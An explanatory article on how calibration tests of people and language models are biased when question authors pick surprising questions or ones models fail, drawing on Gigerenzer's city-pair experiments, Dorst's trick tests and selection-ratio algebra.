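# How question authors' knowledge of the answers biases calibration tests for AI

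## What does a calibration test measure, and what does it assume about its questions?

In a calibration test, a person or an AI model answers a series of questions, such as "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?", and gives a confidence level for each answer. The tester then checks whether the confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Psychologists have given these tests to people for about half a century, often with general-knowledge questions. AI researchers now give them to language models, because a model's "90% sure" is useful to a doctor or a programmer only if about nine in ten such answers are correct.

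Rome is a little over one degree of latitude farther north than New York, but almost everyone asked to choose between them picks New York, according to the psychologists Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. The mistake is reasonable, because New York's winters are much colder than Rome's, and colder cities usually do lie farther north. The same reasoning gives the right answer for Berlin and Rome, so that pair would make a dull quiz question. A quiz writer with an atlas will therefore tend to include the New York pair and leave out the Berlin pair. Someone who judges latitude by climate, and is right about most pairs of cities, can then do badly on the quiz despite reasoning sensibly.

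### Scoring ten answers

Confidence is the probability an answerer gives of its answer being right. An answerer is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, write the condition as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1. On a question with two options, confidence effectively starts at 50%, since an answerer less confident than that should switch to the other option.

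Suppose someone answers ten two-option questions, feels certain about five of them and guesses at the rest.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +20 points |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | −10 points |
| All (mean 75%) | 10 | 7 | 70% | +5 points |

A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, so perfect calibration lies along the diagonal. This person's curve has two points, one below the diagonal for certain answers (overconfidence) and one above it for guesses (underconfidence).

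The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, here 75% − 70% = 5 points. A negative score means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on eleven models and six question sets, and found 88% mean confidence and 79% accuracy, a score of 9 points. The score's weakness is that opposite errors cancel. The person in the table is off by 20 points in one group and 10 in the other, but scores only 5.

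Calibration error avoids the cancelling. The tester sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The table gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 points. Machine-learning papers call this expected calibration error, or ECE. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael and colleagues report the overconfidence score beside it. ECE also depends on the bins. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Small samples can also inflate ECE. Exactly half of five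 guesses cannot be right, so even a perfectly calibrated guesser would show a gap of at least 10 points in the 50% row.

The root-mean-square version averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For the table, it comes to √(½ × 0.20² + ½ × 0.10²) = 0.158, or about 16 points. Kadavath and colleagues consider it better founded in theory, though less common in practice.

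The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The four certain answers that were right add 0 to the total, the certain answer that was wrong adds 1, and each 50% guess adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. The total is 2.25 and the average is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a person who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

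The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, that chance is 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no discrimination. The Brier score of 0.225 equals 0.21, which depends only on the share of right answers (0.7 × 0.3), minus 0.01 for discrimination, plus 0.025 for miscalibration, which is the square of the root-mean-square error. Most of this person's Brier score therefore reflects how many questions they got right, not how they used the confidence scale.

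### Getting a confidence from an AI model

People and language models can both state their confidence as a number. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

A second method calculates confidence from the probabilities a language model computes as it produces text. The model computes a probability for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer, and dividing that by the total for all the answer options gives a confidence. Jiang and colleagues did this with T5, an early Google model. When asked which process yields oxygen and sugar, T5 assigned almost all the probability to respiration, though the correct answer is photosynthesis. The method is sensitive to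 wording. On a question about a character's attitude, the correct answer had a probability of 0.04 when phrased as "devoted" and 0.94 when phrased as "dedicated". Kadavath and colleagues partly avoid this problem by showing the model an answer it has already given, asking whether that answer is true or false, and using the probability of "true" as the confidence.

The tester can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of replies that give the most common answer as its confidence. If seven out of ten replies name Rome, the confidence is 70%. This is called self-consistency. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 ways of estimating confidence, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement between replies, and four use the model's own statements.

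The methods can give different results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares them on one small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation between confidence and being right was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false method, but 50 questions are too few to rank the methods on differences this small. On 50 problems from a mathematics competition, the model gave a usable stated confidence only three times, and those averaged 92%. A calibration score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get its confidence, so two studies of the same model can disagree simply because they used different methods.

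### What the questions stand for

A calibration test uses a sample of questions to estimate how well calibrated the answerer is in general. This requires assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, as Miller (2024) states openly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Under that assumption, Miller's formula for the standard error estimates how far off a result might be by chance. For seven right out of ten, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or 14.5 points, so the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 42% to 98%, and an overconfidence score of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With a thousand questions and the same accuracy, the interval extends only about 3 points either way.

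But the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random draw of questions. If a quiz writer picked the thousand questions because they were surprising, the larger number produces a narrow interval around the wrong value. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A tester can compute benchmark accuracy however the questions came about, but estimating generalized accuracy requires some account of what that universe is and how the questions were selected from it.

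Gigerenzer and colleagues, borrowing from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, call that universe the reference class. One example is all pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Questions drawn at random from a defined reference class form a representative set. Questions chosen in any other way, such as for being interesting, hard or misleading, form a selected set. The same questions can be representative of one class and selected relative to another. For example, a typical batch of quiz questions about cities may represent quiz questions very well but cities very badly. When Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed the research on people's confidence in their knowledge, they found apparently no study that had defined a reference class and sampled from it.

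Random sampling is still uncommon in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used it for all of them. To show why this matters, the paper gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The AIME bans calculators, so its problem writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

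A biased choice of questions can distort calibration as well as accuracy, because even a well-calibrated answerer can lower its confidence on harder questions only if it notices that they are harder. The New York question makes a good quiz question because it looks no harder than the Berlin one. When accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, every measure of miscalibration changes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If the model gets a share a of the questions right, and a is below q, its calibration error is exactly q − a. At a constant 80% confidence, the error is zero when the model gets 80% right and 20 points when it gets 60% right. The paper compares strong and weak models on the same questions, but the same algebra applies to one model on two sets of questions.

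### How knowledge of the answers enters a test

The oldest route is for an author to write questions from known facts. The author of the New York question has looked up the latitudes and seen that the result is surprising. This requires a sense of what people generally expect, but no information about any particular answerer. Much AI testing still works this way. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of benchmarks contained items their authors had written by hand. Authors who know the answers don't have to pick surprising questions, but they can, and quizzes reward them for it.

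Testers of AI models can also select questions by whether a model fails them. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed and that went on to human reviewers. This method selects questions using the models' actual errors, including errors that no human would have foreseen, so it does not depend on anyone's intuition about what is surprising.

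Forecasting tests can also be biased when their questions are written after the answers are known. Forecasters normally face a question before it has an answer, but to avoid waiting months for results, researchers often test models on past events as if they were still to come, and some write the questions afterwards from news reports. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news reports cover events that happened more than unremarkable cases where nothing did. They also point out that some questions never get written. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so nobody working from the news thinks to ask about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 could well have faced that question. The resulting test over-represents some outcomes and omits others, and whether a model looks overconfident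 or underconfident depends on which outcomes are affected.

A separate problem from how questions get into the test, usually called contamination, arises when the model has already seen the test's questions and answers during training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) illustrates it with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having had the answer key. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small open model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on material that included all six in full, repeated three times, compared with 42.5% after training on clean material only.

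Contamination and biased question selection can push a calibration score in opposite directions. A model that has memorised answers gets more questions right, which lowers its overconfidence score unless its confidence rises as much. A test made of questions that models failed has the reverse effect. Test makers usually guard against contamination by keeping some questions private, as Phan and colleagues do, but this doesn't correct biased selection if the private questions had to pass the same filter as the public ones.

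## How does selecting surprising questions make a calibrated answerer look overconfident?

Suppose an answerer gives 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and is well calibrated, so 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. A quiz writer who knows which answers are wrong finds those questions more interesting, and makes a quiz from all 20 of them and half of the other 80. The answerer gets 40 of the quiz's 60 questions right, or 67%. Confidence is still 80% on every question, so the overconfidence score is 13 points. This score comes entirely from the choice of questions, since the answerer hasn't changed and the answer key contains no mistakes.

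If a writer keeps all the misses but only a quarter of the hits, 20 of each remain, and the same answerer scores 50%. If the writer drops every hit, the answerer scores 0% on the remaining 20 questions, still with 80% confidence.

### The selection formula

Let p be the answerer's confidence, and suppose the writer keeps a question with probability a if the answerer gets it right and b if the answerer gets it wrong. A calibrated answerer is right on a share p of all the questions. The writer therefore keeps a share pa of them as hits and a share (1 − p)b as misses, which gives

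accuracy on the quiz = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The result depends only on the selection ratio, b/a, which is how many times more likely a question is to be kept if the answerer gets it wrong than if the answerer gets it right. Keeping all the misses and half of the hits gives a ratio of 2, and so does keeping 2% of the misses and 1% of the hits. So a test-maker who rejects nearly every question doesn't necessarily introduce more bias than one who rejects a few.

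The formula is simpler in odds, because selection divides the odds of being right by the selection ratio, b/a. At 80% confidence, a calibrated answerer's odds are 4 to 1, and a ratio of 2 lowers them to 2 to 1, or 67%. The log-odds fall by the same amount, log(b/a), at every confidence level. The table gives a calibrated answerer's accuracy under several ratios.

| Confidence | Ratio ½ | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Misses only |
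|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% | 0% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 37% | 0% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

The shift in log-odds is constant, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points varies with confidence. With a ratio of 4, the gap is 33 points at 60% confidence, 21 at 90% and only 3 at 99%. The calibration curve therefore falls below the diagonal in the middle and returns to it at the top, where a calibrated answerer makes few errors for the writer to pick. Very strong selection lowers accuracy even at the top of the scale. With a ratio of 100, accuracy at 99% confidence falls to about 50%.

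On two-option questions, selection can also push accuracy below the 50% that guessing would give. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, opens with three questions about which of two American cities has more people, such as Denver or Phoenix. On questions like these, 200 test-takers averaged 75% confidence and 45% accuracy. If they had all been 75% confident on every question and were calibrated on city pairs in general, a selection ratio of about 3.7 would produce that result. Real overconfidence, or a mixture of overconfidence and selection, could also produce it, and the two averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

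The formula also works for an answerer who really is overconfident, if p is replaced by their true accuracy at that confidence level. Someone who is right 80% of the time when 90% confident is overconfident by 10 points. On a quiz with a selection ratio of 2, they would appear overconfident by 23 points, 13 of them due to selection.

Social scientists select by outcome on purpose, because it saves work. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, in which only 1,042 pairs, or 0.34%, were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. In a sample with equal numbers of each, war would appear to have a probability of 50%, since this selection multiplies its odds by about 291. King and Zeng correct for it by subtracting a constant from the log-odds:

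ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the share of wars in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. If we substitute hits for wars, the first quiz has τ = 0.8 and ȳ = 0.667, so the constant is ln(0.5), or −0.69. A selection ratio of 2 lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

Engineers meet the same problem when they train models to detect fraud or predict wildfires. They often keep every fraud but only some of the legitimate transactions, and a model trained on that mixture overestimates the chance of fraud. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the conversion back to real-world probabilities, which follows from Bayes' rule:

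true probability = γπ₀ ÷ (1 − γ + γπ₀)

Here γ is the probability in the selected data and π₀ is the share of ordinary cases that the engineers kept. In the quiz, a third of the answers are wrong and the writer kept half of the hits. With γ = ⅓ and π₀ = ½, the formula gives 20%, the answerer's true error rate. The fraud model learned from skewed data, so its probabilities need correcting before they apply to real transactions. In the quiz, only the test is skewed, so the measured error rate needs correcting rather than the answerer's probabilities, which were already right.

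### Selecting by surprise

So far, the quiz writer has known exactly which questions the answerer misses. A general-knowledge quiz writer usually doesn't know this, and judges which questions are surprising by what people tend to expect. Suppose the writer finds 24 of the 100 questions surprising: 16 of the 20 misses and 8 of the 80 hits. The writer keeps all of the surprising questions and half of the rest, which leaves 18 misses and 44 hits. Accuracy is 71%, compared with 67% when the writer knew the misses, and the selection ratio is 1.6 instead of 2.

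How much bias selecting surprising questions creates therefore depends on how strongly the author's surprise is related to the answerer's errors. If the two were unrelated, selection would keep right and wrong answers at the same rate, and there would be no bias. But sensible answerers often get surprising questions wrong, such as the one about New York and Rome.

Testers of AI models can see which questions the models get wrong and use those errors to select questions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests seven language models as judges, which have to pick the better of two answers when one contains a planted error. Its main "hard subset" consists of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. A judge that made 100 errors would be right on 1,992 of the 2,092 items, or 95%. The hard subset would include all 100 of its errors but only 145 of its correct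 verdicts, those on items that another judge got wrong. Its accuracy there would be 59%, and the selection ratio would be about 14. The paper acknowledges that this subset is biased towards items these judges find difficult. It therefore adds 139 pairs that another model made harder by putting a minor flaw in the good answer and adding one or two true statements to the bad one.

### Selection that leaves calibration intact

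A test measures calibration fairly if, at each confidence level, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be kept. That likelihood can differ between levels, so the questions don't have to be a random sample. Suppose a tester keeps every question on which the answerer was 60% confident and one in ten of those at 90%. Mean confidence and accuracy fall together, and each point on the calibration curve stays where it was. Choosing questions because the answerer is unsure of them therefore doesn't bias the test, and neither does randomly removing questions from a large bank.

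Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a more general result about a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only information the forecaster had when making each forecast. The rule can also use the forecast itself, for example by taking only days with a forecast near 30%. If the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, the forecaster must be certain that over a long enough run of selected days the average forecast will match the share of days with rain. The result fails if the selection can depend on whether it rained, because a tester could then pick only dry days and make that share zero.

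Dawid's theorem describes what a coherent forecaster expects, but the forecaster may be mistaken, so selecting questions by topic can change how calibrated an answerer looks. Suppose an answerer is 80% confident on 50 history questions and 50 geography questions, and gets 45 of the history questions right but only 35 of the geography ones. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the answerer looks perfectly calibrated. On the geography questions alone, accuracy is 70% and the overconfidence score is 10 points. A geography-only test keeps 44% of the hits and 75% of the misses, a selection ratio of 1.7.

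The arithmetic is the same as for the quiz writer's bias, but here the test has exposed a real fault, because the answerer could see which questions were about geography and should have been less confident on them. When a writer picks questions because the answerer gets them wrong, the answerer has no such clue. A topic test is still misleading if someone reads the geography result as a measure of the answerer's confidence in general.

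### What happens to discrimination

Selection can make a calibration score much worse without affecting discrimination. The next table shows a calibrated answerer's results on 100 questions at each of three confidence levels. As before, the quiz includes all the misses and half of the hits.

| Confidence | All questions: right | All questions: wrong | Quiz: right | Quiz: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
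| 60% | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 230 | 70 | 115 | 70 |

Selecting surprising questions lowers accuracy from 77% to 62%, but mean confidence only from 77% to 75%, so the overconfidence score rises from zero to 13 points. Discrimination, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, stays at 0.69.

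The 0.69 stays the same because the writer removed half of the hits at every confidence level. Of all the hits, 74% had a confidence of 80% or more, and so did 74% of the hits left in the quiz. The share is also unchanged at any other cut-off. An ROC curve plots the share of hits above each cut-off against the share of misses above it, and the area under the curve, or AUC, equals 0.69 here. A constant selection ratio leaves the whole curve unchanged.

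Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that AUC has this property and the Brier score lacks it. In the example, the average squared error is 0.06 on hits and 0.50 on misses in both the full set and the quiz. But misses make up 23% of the full set and 38% of the quiz, so the Brier score rises from 0.163 to 0.228.

AUC is reliable only if the selection ratio is constant across confidence levels. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warn that ROC results can mislead when a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates. A quiz writer who favors confident errors would cause this. If the writer keeps all the misses at 80% and 90% confidence but only half of those at 60%, and keeps half of the hits as before, AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.61. The answerer then appears worse at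 telling right answers from wrong ones, and overconfident at the two higher levels.

King and Zeng's correction similarly requires random selection within each outcome group. They give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients differ from the sample not only in having cancer but also in having sought medical care and found the right specialist. Likewise, a writer who picks the most striking misses isn't choosing at random among the misses. If the writer keeps no hits, the tester has nothing to compare the misses with and can't calculate AUC.

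### When selection favours expected answers

A selection ratio below 1 makes a calibrated answerer look underconfident. If the writer keeps all 80 hits and half of the 20 misses, the answerer gets 80 out of 90 right, or 89%, which gives an overconfidence score of −9 points. A well-meaning exam editor could do this by removing any question the best candidates miss, on the assumption that it must be faulty.

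Selection in this direction can also hide overconfidence. The answerer who is right 80% of the time when 90% confident would score 89% on the editor's exam and look almost perfectly calibrated.

A tester who sorts questions by result can find both overconfidence and underconfidence in a single analysis. Dorst points out that even a rational person with good information will look overconfident on the answers they got wrong and underconfident on the answers they got right. If they were 80% confident, that is 80 points above their accuracy on the wrong answers and 20 points below it on the right ones. A weaker version of this effect appears when a tester labels questions "hard" or "easy" by how many people got them right, then draws a separate calibration curve for each group. People who couldn't tell the two groups apart in advance will tend to look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident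 on the easy ones.

### Dorst's trick test

An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), describes an extreme case of selection. A tester starts with a set of claims on which a perfectly rational person would be calibrated, so that, for instance, 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence are true. Before giving the test, the tester removes every true claim without telling the person. The person is still 80% confident in the same claims as before, but all those that remain are false. Dorst calls this a trick test. It makes any rational person who is ever uncertain look overconfident, because someone who is 80% confident in each of many claims expects about 20% of them to be false, and the test includes only the false ones.

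Dorst's construction shows that a gap between confidence and accuracy isn't always evidence of irrational confidence, though Dorst doesn't suggest that real calibration studies are as extreme. AI testing has milder versions. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, assembled 47 "reasoning-trap" questions designed to draw out known kinds of error, partly because models can answer many standard benchmark questions by surface pattern matching. A model that is calibrated on ordinary questions could easily look overconfident on a set like that.

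The trick test seems to conflict with the well-known result that a Bayesian (someone whose degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability) must expect to be calibrated. Dorst proves this result in a footnote. The number of claims in a set that a Bayesian expects to be true is the sum of their confidences in each. If they are 80% confident in each of n claims, they expect 0.8n of them, or 80%, to be true. If they also treat the claims as independent, they must be increasingly sure, as n grows, that the share of true claims will be close to 80%.

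But this result is about the person's own expectations, and the tester may know more. As Dorst writes of such Bayesians, "we are not them, and we know things that they do not." In the first quiz, an answerer who didn't know how the writer chose the 60 questions would be right to expect 48 correct answers and to put the chance of getting 40 or fewer at only about 1%. The writer knew in advance that the answerer would get exactly 40.

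Dorst states the conditions under which a tester can infer from a poor calibration score that a person's confidence is irrational. One condition, called Deference, is that if the tester learned that the person's evidence justified an average confidence of 80% in some group of answers, the tester should be 80% confident in each of them. This condition fails when the tester knows that the questions are tricky, because the tester should then expect fewer than 80% of the answers to be right.

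Dorst gives a numerical example of how much this can matter. Someone has given 80% confidence on each of 50 questions. Before seeing the results, the tester thinks the average justified confidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. Dorst counts an average below 75% as substantial overconfidence, so the tester starts with a 37.5% chance of that. If 70% of the answers are right, the chance rises to 78%. But if the tester already knew that the questions were tricky enough to lower expected accuracy by 10 points, whatever the justified confidence, the same result would lower the chance from 37.5% to 22%.

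### Linked questions

Dorst's other condition, Independence, is that once the tester knows the average justified confidence, learning that some answers are right or wrong shouldn't change the tester's view of the rest. A calibration test can fail this condition even if no one selects the questions. Dorst describes an urn containing 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. For each toss, the rational confidence in heads is 60%. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so the share of heads will be 100% or 0%, and a rational answerer is certain to be off by 40 or 60 points.

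This error has no consistent direction. Over many repetitions, with a new coin drawn each time, 60% of the tosses would come up heads. But a hundred tosses of one coin contain no more information than a single toss. Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 5 points for 100 independent questions at 60% accuracy, while the true standard error for 100 tosses of a coin from the urn is 49 points. Forecasting questions that all depend on one election have a milder form of this problem. A large gap between confidence and accuracy on such a set may come from one unlucky forecast counted many times.

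The answerer in the urn case has to state every confidence before seeing any toss, but Dawid's theorem assumes that the forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast. The theorem holds even when the events are linked. If the answerer could see the first toss, they would know which kind of coin it was and could predict all the other tosses correctly and with certainty.

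## Do people who know the answers choose misleading questions?

Quiz writers bias a calibration test only if the questions they find interesting are also ones that people tend to get wrong. Psychologists have looked for this by comparing people's results on questions chosen by writers and questions drawn at random. People look clearly overconfident on the chosen questions and close to calibrated on the random ones. This fits the idea that writers favour misleading questions, though most of the evidence comes from finished question sets rather than from watching writers choose.

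Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the idea with a story about two expert wine tasters, K and O. K gives O a bottle on the condition that O guesses where the grapes grew. O knows the signs to look for and can usually name a region with some confidence. But O also knows that K sometimes picks an atypical wine to test O's limits. O might therefore be 80% confident about each bottle and still expect to get fewer than 80% of them right over the years.

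Suppose K switches to buying a random selection of French reds without telling O. O's confidence in each guess will now be about right, but O, still expecting tricks, will underestimate how many guesses were right overall. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted the same pattern for general-knowledge tests. On quiz questions, people should be overconfident in single answers but accurately estimate how many they got right. On random questions, their confidence in single answers should be accurate, but they should underestimate their total.

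### How a good clue leads to a wrong answer

Some people who are asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants remember the populations. The rest rely on clues, which psychologists call cues. A good cue in West Germany was whether a city had a football team in the Bundesliga, the national league of the 18 best teams. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked all pairs of cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which one city had a team and the other didn't. The city with the team was larger in 91% of these pairs, a percentage called the cue's validity.

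In their theory, a person tries cues roughly in order of validity and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. They pick the city that cue indicates and give the cue's validity as their confidence, so someone using the football cue would be 91% confident. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and says 50%. The theory also assumes that people learn validities fairly accurately from years of noticing which things go together.

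Someone who answers like this will be calibrated on random pairs of cities. But suppose a quiz writer is four times as likely to keep a pair when the football cue points to the wrong city as when it points to the right one. On the quiz's pairs where the cue applies, the same person will still be 91% confident but will be right only 72% of the time.

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the American example of asking whether Atlanta or Baltimore had more people. Baltimore did, but only Atlanta had one of the world's fifty busiest airports. Among the fifty largest US cities, the busy-airport cue was right 60% of the time, so someone who relied on it should have been 60% confident. A tester who collected pairs like Atlanta and Baltimore would make this person look overconfident.

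People can therefore be overconfident on a quiz for two reasons. They may overrate their cues, or the quiz may include too many questions on which good cues fail. Randomly chosen questions can separate these explanations, because people who overrate their cues will be overconfident on those too.

### Random city pairs and quiz questions

For their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other. This gave 300 questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Solingen or Heidelberg?" They took another 50 questions from a 1982 study, including whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions and, after each one, rated their confidence in their answer from 50% to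 100%. Half of them started with the city questions and half with the questions from the 1982 study.

The table shows the results, together with those of a second experiment.

| Experiment | Questions | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiz questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
| 1 | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| 2 | Quiz questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points |
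| 2 | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points |

In the first experiment, the students were 19 points less accurate on the quiz questions than on the city pairs but only 4 points less confident, so they had noticed only a small part of the extra difficulty. If they had been 66.7% confident on every quiz question, and calibrated on such topics in general, a selection ratio of about 1.8 would have lowered their accuracy to 52.9%.

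The score of −0.9 on the city pairs combines underconfidence at the bottom of the scale with overconfidence at the top, where the students got only 90.8% of the answers they were certain of right. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that faulty memory explains some of the errors at the top, since a person who misremembers a population can still feel certain of it. On the quiz questions, only 72.4% of the answers given with certainty were right.

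The experiment also tested two standard remedies for overconfidence. The researchers warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge. They also offered half of the warned students and half of the unwarned students a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The warning made no measurable difference. The prize raised overconfidence by an average of 3.6 points across the confidence levels, mainly because unwarned students became more confident without becoming more accurate. The choice of questions had about four times as large an effect on overconfidence as the prize did.

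The two sets differed in subject as well as in how the questions were chosen, so people might judge their knowledge of cities more accurately than their knowledge of Buddha and zips. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore picked 50 of the city pairs to match the 50 quiz questions in difficulty, measured by the percentage of correct answers. The students were about as overconfident on these pairs as on the quiz questions.

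The matched pairs rule out the subject as the explanation and show that selection alone can produce overconfidence of this size. But the researchers selected the pairs by how often people got them right, which is outcome-based selection, so we can't infer from the result whether the people who wrote the 1982 questions did anything similar. Someone who thinks all hard questions produce overconfidence would have predicted the same result.

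In the second experiment, 97 new students answered the quiz questions and 210 pairs made from a new random sample of 21 cities. This time the researchers told them, orally and in writing, that the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level should equal that level. They also gave about half of the students a scale from 0% to 100%, in case the usual lower limit of 50% was raising confidence. It wasn't, since students with the full scale hardly ever went below 50%. Overconfidence on the quiz questions was about as large as before, while on the city pairs it was small but not quite zero. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident on the city pairs and 92 on the quiz questions.

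The students' estimates of how many answers they had right also followed the pattern in the wine story. In the first experiment, they gave an estimate after every 50 questions. These estimates were too low by an average of about one answer in 50 for the quiz questions and about nine in 50 for the city pairs. One student estimated 28 correct answers on the first 50 city pairs but had 40. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their total on the city pairs.

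People who were too sure of themselves should also have overestimated their totals. The students seem instead to have expected a typical quiz with the usual share of trick questions, which was right for the quiz but wrong for the random pairs. This doesn't settle whether they should also have been less confident in single answers. Most students in the second experiment said afterwards that they had felt certain of each answer, but knew that some would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which.

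### Evidence about how authors choose

Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University in Sweden, developed a similar explanation at about the same time. His 1994 paper is titled *The Overconfidence Phenomenon as a Consequence of Informal Experimenter-Guided Selection of Almanac Items*. (Almanac items are factual questions that a reference book can settle.) *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that the representative questions in the 1994 study and in the Konstanz experiments gave overconfidence scores near zero, with accuracy between 70% and 80%.

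The Konstanz researchers used an existing set of quiz questions and didn't see how its authors had chosen them, so they inferred the selection from its apparent effects. The same results could have arisen if the authors had looked for difficult subjects rather than surprising answers. People might overrate how reliable their cues are on such subjects, and their overconfidence would then be real.

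Comparing general-knowledge questions with questions that nobody can yet answer comes closer to testing the effect of an author's knowledge. In 1987, the psychologists Ronis and Yates asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and to predict the results of upcoming basketball games. In all three groups they tested, people got more of the general-knowledge questions right but were also more overconfident on them. This was puzzling because studies usually find more overconfidence on harder sets of questions.

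Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the puzzle by pointing out that the experimenters knew the answers to the general-knowledge questions but not the results of the games. Someone writing general-knowledge questions can look for surprising answers, but experimenters could have picked the games that people would get wrong "only with clairvoyance". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this knowledge, because basketball and general knowledge differ in other ways. For example, people who follow basketball see the results of many games, so they have more chances to find out how good their predictions are.

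Testers can also select misleading questions by accident. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, people heard two tones and judged which one lasted longer. They were almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer and very overconfident when the first was. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a known illusion in which the more recent of two tones seems to last longer. So every trial with a longer first tone was misleading, though Dawes had not chosen them for that reason. In an extreme case, people tested on a textbook chapter of optical illusions would look hugely overconfident about what they see, although eyesight is generally reliable.

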